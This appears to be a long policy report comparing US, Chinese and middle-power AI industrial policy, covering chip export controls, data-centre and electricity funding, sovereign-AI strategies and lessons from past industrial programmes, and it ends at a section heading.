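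The rule left an odd gap. Officials would still, by default, refuse a Chinese company H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but the company could rent the same chips, or better ones, in a Malaysian data centre that someone else owned.

The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s or H200s). Frontier laboratories train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the limit should catch any serious attempt to train a frontier model. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, which would be enough to run models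 but would make it awkward to train a large one.

*U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November and that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

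The rule will be difficult to enforce. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for a social media app, but the chips that run these systems can also train a language model. An inspector would need to know what the chips were computing as well as who had rented them. American officials have also struggled to keep track of where chips are. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI Technology* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

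Chinese companies would rather buy chips openly and use them at home, so their need to rent or smuggle them suggests that the controls hurt, but also that some chips still get through. Nobody outside the companies and perhaps the intelligence agencies can say how many, so estimates of how far the controls have slowed China are mostly guesswork. The controls also help Huawei, because customers who can't get Nvidia's best chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones. Beijing also seems to think that restricting Nvidia's chips helps Huawei, and in January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly held up shipments of Nvidia's H200.

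American policy has changed direction several times in two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule on chip exports to most of the world, which the Trump administration never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them a few months later in return for 15% of the revenue. In September it extended trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, but six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The latest rule came out as Trump left for talks with Xi Jinping, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens Beijing over technology before such meetings. Because a control might disappear in the next trade deal, Chinese companies have a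 reason to stockpile chips and American companies have a reason to delay their plans.

### Data centres: who pays?

The July 2025 order on data centres offers faster federal reviews to large projects, such as those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million. It also directs agencies to make federal land available. The Energy Department has chosen four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and wants data centres running there by the end of 2027. President Biden had also opened federal land to data centres, but his order required developers to buy clean energy. Trump revoked that order after six months but kept the use of federal land.

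Most data centres stand on private land, where state and local governments and electricity companies have more say than Washington. They are also privately funded. After their first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. By late October their plans totalled $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the four had spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter.

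Federal agencies committed about $5.9 billion to AI in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, an amount the four companies would spend in three days at the rate planned for 2026. Research grants made up $5.1 billion of the federal total, and contracts and other agreements made up the rest.

This comparison exaggerates the difference for several reasons.

- The figures are for different years. Both kinds of spending have been growing quickly.
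- The companies' plans cover the whole world and everything they build, including Amazon's warehouses.
- The federal count leaves out secret contracts and most of the help that government gives through the tax system. The credit on one $20 billion chip factory would exceed the entire $5.9 billion.
- A grant pays for research that may never earn anything. A company buys chips to sell their use.

The US government also supports private spending through the tax system. Since July 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. For $1 billion of servers, at the 21% corporate tax rate, this cuts the first-year tax bill by up to $210 million. Companies would otherwise have received the deduction over several years, so the measure works like an interest-free loan. Even allowing for public support, private companies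 provide most of the money and decide what to build.

The government therefore depends on investors staying patient. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. They can borrow to cover the shortfall, as Alphabet and Meta plan to do. But if investors lose confidence, American data centre construction could slow sharply despite the Action Plan.

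The state plays a much bigger role in China than in the United States. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that China would spend 600 billion to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) on AI that year, with about 400 billion yuan coming from government. Stanford HAI counts 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China and 41 in North America. These counts do not reflect the machines' size, and privately owned American clusters hold most of the world's large-scale computing power.

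Since 2022 China's central planners have steered data centres towards eight hub regions, several of them in the west, where land and electricity are cheap. Cities also subsidise companies that rent computing power. In 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $85 million) of vouchers that cover up to 80% of a company's rental costs. Such vouchers help small firms that could not build their own data centres, and they bring customers to centres the state has already paid for.

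Those centres need the customers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of them were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, and that developers had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Demand has grown a lot since then, so the centres may be busier now. But many were too small or too far from their users, and their different makes of chip didn't work well together. Provincial officials had built them because every province wanted an AI industry. Xi asked at a conference that month whether every province had to go into AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

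Tran (2026) warns in *Who Can Change Course?* that English-language evidence on Chinese finance and implementation is patchy, and that a lack of evidence for a capacity does not show that China lacks that capacity. Poor utilisation figures may also reach foreign readers more easily than reports of data centres that work well.

### Electricity

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is building far more capacity. In 2024 it added about 429 gigawatts, compared with about 49 gigawatts of large power plants in the United States. More than four-fifths of the Chinese additions were wind and solar, which produce less over a year than gas or nuclear plants of the same size, so the gap in electricity generated is smaller, though still very large.

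State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's electricity grid, plans to invest 4 trillion yuan, or about $570 billion, between 2026 and 2030. Very little of this is specifically for AI, but data centres will benefit. Some provinces, including Gansu and Guizhou, have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. These chips need more electricity for the same work, so the discount is partly a subsidy to their makers.

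The United States has no national electricity company. Private utilities build most of the plants, and state regulators approve the utilities' prices. A typical project that started operating in 2023 did so about five years after its developer applied to connect to the grid. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. The department can also order old plants to stay open in an emergency, and it has done so with several coal plants.

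But other federal decisions have reduced the supply of electricity. The tax law of July 2025 ended credits for wind and solar projects that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. In August 2025 the administration stopped work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm about 80% complete, until a court let it continue. Supporters of these decisions say that data centres need power at all hours, which wind and sun don't provide. But new gas turbines have long waiting lists and new reactors take many years, while solar panels and batteries are among the fastest to build.

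Shortages of physical capacity already limit how much companies can spend. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald.

### Data and skilled people

A government can supply AI developers with the data it owns. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which combines federal scientific data with the national laboratories' supercomputers so that researchers can train models and test ideas. The order gave the department 270 days, or until 21 August 2026, to show that the system worked on at least one scientific problem. In December the department announced $320 million for related work, and 24 organisations agreed to collaborate.

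The Genesis Mission aims to speed up science, unlike the race to AGI that a congressional commission proposed a year earlier. Stanford HAI notes the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but the mission's first funding is about 1% of what the atomic bomb cost in today's money. Books, websites and software make up far more of the training data for general models, and in the United States companies and courts decide who may use these works.

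China created a National Data Administration in 2023 to get more use out of data held by public bodies and companies. It has set up bases in seven cities where workers label data for AI training, and Shanghai's subsidies include 100 million yuan of vouchers for buying data. A city can order the release of its own traffic records, but it is harder to make companies share information that gives them an advantage over rivals. Published figures mostly count projects rather than measure whether they improved any AI models.

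The United States starts well ahead of China in skilled people but is taking risks with its lead. In 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. The Action Plan calls for more AI training for Americans, and an executive order of April 2025 promotes it in schools, but a child who benefits now won't be a researcher for a decade or more. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad. OpenAI can afford the fee for a star researcher, but a small firm or university may not be able to.

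The next month China introduced the K visa, which lets young scientists and engineers come without a job offer, though language, pay and political controls still discourage many talented foreigners. More than 500 Chinese universities also offer AI degrees.

### Demand

China's AI Plus plan mainly aims to increase demand for AI. It calls for AI devices and agents to pass 70% "penetration" by 2027 in six areas, including industry, science, consumer goods and government, and to pass 90% by 2030. The State Council did not explain how to calculate penetration, so a factory with one AI camera on its production line might count the same as one that had reorganised all its work around AI.

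The Chinese government can tell state-owned companies, which dominate banking, energy and telecommunications, to start AI projects, but private companies and consumers will adopt AI only if they want it. According to a state body, 602 million people in China used generative AI by December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier and about 43% of the population. Most of this use came from free private apps, and the figure is a better measure of chatbot use on phones than of AI use in factories.

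Open-weight models help to spread AI because a hospital or factory can adapt one without paying for each use. The AI Plus plan encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects and to count such contributions when evaluating staff. But DeepSeek and Alibaba had already published their models for commercial reasons before the plan existed. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American ones. The American Action Plan also favours open-weight models, but the leading American laboratories mostly earn their money by keeping their best models closed.

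The US government buys too little AI to shape the market. Its July 2025 order on exports is more ambitious. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign customers, and the Commerce Department chooses priority packages and helps them get federal financing and diplomatic support. The programme could bring American suppliers large orders, but it conflicts with the export controls whenever a customer is in a country that the government suspects of passing chips on.

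### What can each government direct?

The US government can block things much faster than it can build them. It can refuse export licences, open federal land, direct its own laboratories and decide what it buys. But Microsoft chooses where to put its data centres, state commissions decide what customers pay for electricity, and Intel's managers run the company even though the government owns a tenth of it. The American strategy works well as long as private companies want roughly what the government wants. Companies have strong reasons to want more chips and data centres but much less reason to keep spare capacity for an emergency, and the Action Plan provides no money for them to do so.

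Beijing can direct the grid, the state banks, the state-owned companies and the careers of provincial officials, so it is better placed than Washington to build something that nobody will profit from for ten years. But it can only encourage private laboratories to invent, and it can't order a factory to produce fewer faulty chips. Its officials may also obey too eagerly. A provincial data centre that stands half empty can still help the official who opened it, because promotion may come before anyone checks how much customers use it. When Washington subsidises a bad project, investors who have put in their own money often object.

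The table gives the main instruments for each input. The amounts cover different periods and purposes, so adding them up would not show which country spends more.

| Input | American instruments | American money | Chinese instruments | Chinese money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Grants, tax credit, government shareholdings, export controls | Nearly $53 billion under the CHIPS Act, plus a 35% tax credit without a fixed total | State investment funds; Chinese chips in state-funded data centres | 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) in the third Big Fund |
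| Data centres | Faster permits, federal land, tax deductions | Mostly private: four companies plan $720–740 billion for 2026 | Eight hub regions, vouchers for users | About 400 billion yuan from government in 2025, on one estimate |
| Electricity | Loans, emergency orders to keep plants open | $1 billion loan for Three Mile Island, among others | State-owned grid, discounts for data centres | 4 trillion yuan ($570 billion) for 2026–30, for all users |
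| Data | Genesis Mission | $320 million announced in December 2025 | National Data Administration, labelling bases, data vouchers | 100 million yuan of vouchers in Shanghai; no national total |
| Skilled people | AI training in schools; work visas, at a higher price | No separate total | University places, K visa | No separate total |
| Demand | Federal purchases, export packages | $0.81 billion of purchases in 2024 | AI Plus targets, orders to state-owned companies, support for open-weight models | No separate total |

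## What can countries without frontier laboratories do?

The United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Other governments can regulate frontier models, buy them and sometimes test them, but they can't be sure of keeping access to them. Many now want *sovereign AI*, meaning AI capability that a state can keep using, on its own terms, if foreign suppliers or governments withdraw their support. A data centre on national soil doesn't meet this definition if an American company can stop its services by closing an account.

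### What a state depends on

| What the state needs | How it could lose it | When it would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | The developer closes accounts, by choice or under orders | Within hours |
| Cloud services | The provider suspends a customer, for example because of sanctions | Within hours or days |
| Updates and support | The supplier stops sending new versions and repairs | Over months, as the system ages |
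| Chips | A foreign government refuses export licences | When the state next has to expand or replace its computers |

A supplier can withdraw services because of sanctions imposed by neither its own government nor the customer's. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with a large Russian shareholder, because of European Union sanctions. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

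A chip that has already arrived keeps working after an export ban, so a state has more time to react. But licence rules can affect who builds its data centres. About 40 countries needed American licences for advanced chips before the November 2026 rule added five more, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). That rule has an exception for American companies, so an American cloud company may find it easier to expand in Malaysia than a Malaysian one does, which is awkward for a government that wants to rely less on American clouds. The law firm Dechert warns in *New AI Export Controls* (2026) that licence problems can delay projects and reduce the value of a lender's collateral, which may make data centres harder to finance.

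### How foreign users lost access in 2026

In April Anthropic chose to offer Mythos only to the American government and a few dozen security and technology companies, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. The American government's export controls of 12 June were instead based on nationality. They covered every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

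According to Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched off Mythos and Fable for everyone. Foreign customers therefore lost their best tools, though the law firm Greenberg Traurig says Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos on 30 June, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that this settled the matter only for those two models. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July with tighter safeguards, while Mythos stayed restricted to approved partners. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos in July, but it already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Having a second supplier helped the Commission, although both suppliers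 were American.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. It wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister.

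Access came back within weeks in both cases, but Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argued in August against dismissing such interruptions as accidents. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), they expected governments to reuse such powers once they had tried them, and the British case followed a month later.

Buying from China would carry a similar risk. Its commerce ministry has met technology companies to discuss limits on exporting their best models, according to reports cited in Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*.

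### Buying independence in layers

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that states decide separately how much independence to seek at each layer of AI. They distinguish training a model from *inference*, which means running a trained model. A state that controls inference can keep its services going during a dispute, even if it could never have trained the model itself.

| Layer | What the state gets | Rough cost |
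|---|---|---|
| Inference | Computers under national control that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and governance | Control over the data that AI systems use, and legal power to inspect the systems | Modest, mainly for legal and administrative work |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model |
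| Evaluation and skills | People who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Suppose a country spent $100 million on computers, $5 million on each of two national models, and $30 million a year on testing and training staff. Over three years, the total would be $200 million, plus electricity and maintenance. By comparison, a cluster of 100,000 chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

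With the $100 million, the country could run 30 to 50 copies of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, each serving many users at once. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 chips, which would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by the cluster's price. A small buyer might pay more per chip.

The cost estimates in the table are rough and come from a draft article that has not been peer reviewed. But even if the true costs were three times as high, they would be well below the cost of a frontier cluster.

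A state that owns the computers should also store the model's files itself, because a website that distributes them can close. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend keeping lawfully obtained copies because in July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Tran adds that a model hosted within the country may still need foreign software tools and updates.

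### Why not train a frontier model?

The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and faster since 2020. Meanwhile, better methods have halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. For a model that cost $50 million to train in 2023, these rates imply:

cost of matching it in 2026: $50 million ÷ 2<sup>36/8</sup> ≈ $2.2 million

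cost of a frontier model in 2026: $50 million × 2.4<sup>3</sup> ≈ $690 million

At the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost since 2020, the frontier model would cost more than $2 billion. A state can afford to build an old model, but it has to spend more every year to keep up with the newest ones. It would also need experienced researchers, who are scarce, and power supplies that take years to build. Woodward and Rogoyski advise against trying, because spending the money elsewhere would do more for security.

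The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek seems to be a partial counterexample. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), it reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $5.6 million. This figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of building the laboratory, all of which a country starting from nothing would have to pay for. Still, DeepSeek shows that a skilled team can get closer to the frontier than its budget suggests, so the advice is less convincing for a country that already has such a team.

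### The missing defensive tools

The layers would keep a state's services running but wouldn't give its defenders the best tools. In July 2026, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. In a simulated company network with 32 steps to full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

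The gap was wider on a test of exploiting 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. But a trusted defender with special access might, and a skilled attacker could get round the safeguards.

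Defenders can do a lot without a frontier model. Older models can sort through security logs, review code and help decide which flaws to fix first. Most known AI-assisted attacks have exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Fixing these would probably protect a poor country more than any model, but it wouldn't protect against newly discovered flaws that only the best models can find.

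Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees of access. Under their proposal, the American government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first and exempt their cyber defenders from restrictions. In return, allies could offer security commitments or access to technology that the United States needs. In November ten countries, including Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), signed an American-led declaration on safeguarding AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Its purpose is to prevent unauthorised transfers and misuse rather than to guarantee access.

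The United States also has a reason to offer guarantees. For years it deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being an ally. If Washington keeps withdrawing models, its allies have a similar reason to fund alternatives, which American companies don't want.

### What have governments delivered?

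The table separates working systems from plans. The amounts cover different periods and purposes, so they don't rank the five programmes.

| | Money | Delivered | Announced or under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £2 billion committed to public compute; £500 million for investment by the Sovereign AI Unit | About 21 exaFLOPS of public AI capacity, up from about 2 in a year | £750 million supercomputer for 2030; national open-weight model due in late 2026 |
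| European Union | Up to €10 billion of public money for AI gigafactories | JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 AI chips | Up to seven gigafactories, the first running around mid-2028 |
| Japan | No comparable total | ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer with 6,128 AI chips | Cluster of about 27,500 chips for the Noetra project |
| India | Mission of about $1.2 billion, approved in 2024 | Subsidised access to about 38,000 chips; models for Indian languages | Supercomputer with money from the UAE and American chips |
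| UAE | About $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024, reportedly | Falcon open-weight models | Five-gigawatt AI campus |

Governments count different kinds of calculation when they report computing power in exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations a second), so their figures cannot be compared directly. Britain's figure of 21 exaFLOPS is for quick, less precise calculations on 8-bit numbers, while the 6.22 that Japan gives for ABCI 3.0 is for calculations on 16-bit numbers. Britain's main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, is similar in size to ABCI, with about 5,400 AI chips to ABCI's 6,128 of the same generation. Colossus 2, an American company's cluster, has about 550,000 newer chips.

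**Britain** built this capacity quickly, from a very low base. Its plans cover most of the layers that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, and the government doesn't promise in its official documents to match the frontier. Its public policy is less consistent. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that Britain pays for compute and research without arranging for public bodies to use the results. Britain also supports its own AI companies while enforcing competition law less vigorously against the large technology firms they must compete with.

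The **European Union** has the largest gap between its announcements and its results. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, which was meant to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for gigafactories (very large data centres for training AI). In July 2026 it opened a tender offering up to €10 billion of public money, roughly half of it from Brussels, and it hopes to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that the public commitment has shrunk.

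The European Commission also wants public bodies to "buy European" more often. Its Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed in June 2026, would have them consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI systems. Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many purchases. Buying from a European company would also add little to Europe's independence if the company resold an American model.

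**Japan** is focusing on AI for robots and factories rather than another chatbot. The government has selected Noetra, a venture in which 44 companies and organisations have invested. Noetra plans a multimodal model for around fiscal 2028 and a robotics model for around fiscal 2030. Its planned computing cluster would be over four times the size of the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer, but would also use Nvidia chips.

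India subsidises companies and researchers who rent chips from private data centres, so it has not had to wait for a new national supercomputer. Sarvam, a government-backed developer, trains models on Indian languages for use in health and education. These models meet a need that American laboratories have less reason to address, though they don't match the best American models.

The **UAE** has spent the most, but its $148 billion includes investments in other countries. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology. It may get far more compute than Britain, but it will depend just as much on American permission.

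The UAE has one of the highest rates of AI use. Microsoft estimated that 64% of its working-age population used AI at the end of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. A country can therefore use AI widely without a frontier laboratory. But much of this use probably involves foreign chatbots, which makes the country more vulnerable if they become unavailable. Official figures for most of these programmes describe money and chips in much more detail than the services people receive, so it is hard to tell whether the spending has improved hospitals or tax offices.

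### Could middle powers work together?

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool what is too expensive for each alone, such as large training runs, data centres and testing. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and a large majority could approve major spending so that no single country could block it. Each country would still build its own applications.

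South Korea would be a valuable member. It makes much of the fast memory that AI chips need, and it produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 59 from the United States. But the members' joint compute would still be small. JUPITER, Isambard-AI, ABCI 3.0 and the planned Noetra cluster would together have about 63,000 chips, fewer than a single frontier cluster. The chips would be of different generations, and training one model across sites on two continents would be very difficult. Sharing test results and spare capacity for inference would be easier, and several small countries could share a data centre that none of them could justify alone.

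**Reciprocal procurement** looks more promising. European, Japanese and Korean governments would reserve part of their spending for AI from companies in any of the participating countries. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed 0.5% of that, suppliers could count on €10 billion of orders a year, as much as all the public money in the gigafactory tender. Most public spending goes on things like roads and medicines, so officials would have to find suitable purchases. World Trade Organization rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, though they allow some exceptions for security.

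Guaranteed orders would help a company borrow money and learn from real use, but they could also keep a bad supplier in business. Governments could reduce this risk by setting performance requirements and letting companies from several member countries compete for each order. Guaranteed orders would be harder to defend if a hospital had to buy a worse diagnostic tool just to support an ally's industry.

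According to Brookings, the best market for a coalition is industrial AI, which controls machines, power grids, railways and hospitals. American companies are less dominant in this market than in chatbots, and Japanese and European manufacturers have decades of factory data. A shared model could learn from this data without it leaving each company's site.

China is already very strong in this field. It accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan. A coalition would struggle to compete on price, so Brookings suggests that it focus on buyers who care which country's laws apply to their supplier. A power company may pay extra for a controller that a rival state can't influence, but a toy factory probably won't. The plan will work only if enough buyers are like the power company.

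Joint projects also need an organisation that is clearly responsible for the product. Airbus, the European aircraft maker, had its own capital and customers and was responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had many members but little capital, and no single organisation was responsible for a product. It never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

The United States might object even to a well-run coalition. Most of the likely members have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on secure AI supply chains. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to have been a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a group of American allies. Reuters couldn't establish whether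 the department would send the letter.

### Is partial independence worth the cost?

Cost is a much stronger objection to some of these plans than to others. A country that spent $200 million over three years on the layers could think of the money as insurance, and the computers would do useful work even if nobody ever withdrew a model. The larger coalition that Brookings has in mind would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings concedes that existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide only tens of billions. Governments shouldn't delay the affordable layers while they negotiate over the rest.

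Dozens of countries also risk paying for nearly identical systems. *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* (Kerry and Mishra, 2026) recommends that a country choose two or three industries in which it is already strong. Bangladesh could use AI to check the quality of clothes, and Indonesia could use it to run ports. This is good economic advice, but it was published in March, before the June withdrawal. A port that depends on a foreign model would still need a fallback. A country can specialise and also buy a modest amount of inference capacity, especially if it shares the computers with its neighbours.

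Chips are the hardest dependence to remove. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS finding that about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A state that leaves an American cloud for its own data centre may only exchange one American supplier for another. Europe, Japan and South Korea have some leverage, because American companies need their chipmaking machines, materials and memory. Brookings advises them not to use these supplies as a threat, since both sides would lose from a confrontation.

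Owning chips instead of renting cloud computing improves a state's position, because a ban on new chips leaves the old ones running. A state with its own computers and stored models could keep essential services going for several years while it negotiated or looked for another supplier, as long as it had spare parts for the chips that failed.

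## What does the record of industrial policy show?

Most of the AI programmes in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere are too new to judge by their results. But governments have long tried to build up chosen industries, and economists have studied some of those attempts closely.

### The case for and against

Markets reward some useful activities too little. A company that learns to make a better chip can't keep all the benefit, because its engineers change jobs and its competitors study its products. Economists call the benefit to others a *spillover*. Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated in *Sematech* that most knowledge about producing chips stays inside the firm that gained it, but that a significant fraction reaches other firms. Because companies ignore that fraction when they set their budgets, they do less research than would be best for the country, and a subsidy can make up the difference.

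Markets can also fail when investments depend on each other. Suppose a plant that packages chips would make money only with a chip factory nearby, and the factory would make money only with the plant. Neither company wants to build first, although both would profit if both built. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) points out that this *coordination failure* may not need a subsidy. A government could get the two companies to commit at the same time, or it could guarantee each of them against a loss, and it would never have to pay out on the guarantees if it had understood the problem correctly.

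Security of supply is another reason to intervene. A phone maker that buys chips from the cheapest foreign factory doesn't consider the harm to its country if a war cuts off the supply. Choices that are sensible for each company can together leave the country dependent on Taiwan for chips.

The usual objections to industrial policy are practical. Officials may not know which industries have large spillovers, the companies that do know have a reason to exaggerate, and the money may go to whoever lobbies best. Juhász and colleagues reply that health and education policy have the same problems, yet people argue about how governments should run schools, not whether they should. Their comparison works better for some measures than for others. A government that builds a port has to choose a location, and so has to favour some industries, but it does not have to lend billions to a single company.

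Governments may also bid against each other. If one country subsidises chip factories, others may have to pay to keep theirs, and the companies collect from both. Some of the research that Juhász and colleagues review suggests that a country acting alone may lose its gains through lower export prices, while coordinated policies could bring large gains. But *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that competing policies can leave both countries better off if the product has *network externalities*, meaning that it becomes more useful as more people use it. Without subsidies, companies make too little of such a product, so the rival subsidies partly correct the shortage. The argument applies less well to chips, because a chip works the same however many people own one.

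### Why success is hard to measure

Governments don't choose industries at random, which makes it hard to tell what their help achieved. Juhász and colleagues show this with a small model of how an industry grows. With example numbers, it looks like this:

growth (%) = 10 × (1 − m × (1 − s)) − 5s<sup>2</sup>

Without any market failure, the industry would grow by 10% a year. Market failure removes a share *m* of that growth, and a subsidy corrects a share *s* of the failure. The last term is the cost of the subsidy, which rises faster as the subsidy gets bigger. With these numbers, a government that cares only about growth would set *s* equal to *m*.

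| Government | Industry | m | s | Growth without a subsidy | Growth with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Software | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Honest | Chips | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Corrupt | Software | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Corrupt | Steel, which the minister's friends own | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8.0% | 6.4% |

A researcher can see the subsidies and the final growth rates, but not *m* or what would have happened without a subsidy. Under both governments, the industry with the larger subsidy grows more slowly, but the honest government raises its chip industry's growth by 1.8 percentage points, while the corrupt one lowers its steel industry's growth by 1.6 points. Early studies found a similar negative relationship between subsidies and growth, and took it as evidence that industrial policy fails. Juhász and colleagues argue that the same data would fit a government doing everything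 right.

Newer studies use historical accidents that affected some places more than others. Between 1806 and 1813, the Napoleonic blockade against Britain protected some French regions from British cotton yarn better than it protected others. The better-protected regions built more mechanical spinning capacity and kept their advantage after the blockade ended. This is good evidence that temporary protection can create a lasting industry. But no ministry had chosen cotton spinning for protection, so it doesn't show that officials would have chosen the right industry.

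### Six programmes

The costs below are rough and cover different things, so they are a guide to scale only.

| Programme | Aim | Main instrument | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's heavy-industry drive, 1973–79 | The materials and machinery that an arms industry needs | Cheap loans to chosen industries | No reliable total |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–92 | Computers that could reason | A joint research institute | About 54 billion yen ($400 million) |
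| SEMATECH, United States, federally funded until 1996 | Better ways to manufacture chips | A research consortium | About $100 million a year |
| Operation Warp Speed, United States, 2020–21 | 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine | Advance purchases from several companies | Roughly $18 billion |
| CHIPS Act, United States, since 2022 | More chip production at home | Grants, loans and a tax credit | $39 billion for factories and suppliers, $11 billion for research, plus the tax credit |
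| China's "Big Fund", since 2014 | Less dependence on foreign chips | State investment funds | 687 billion yuan raised in three rounds |

#### South Korea and China

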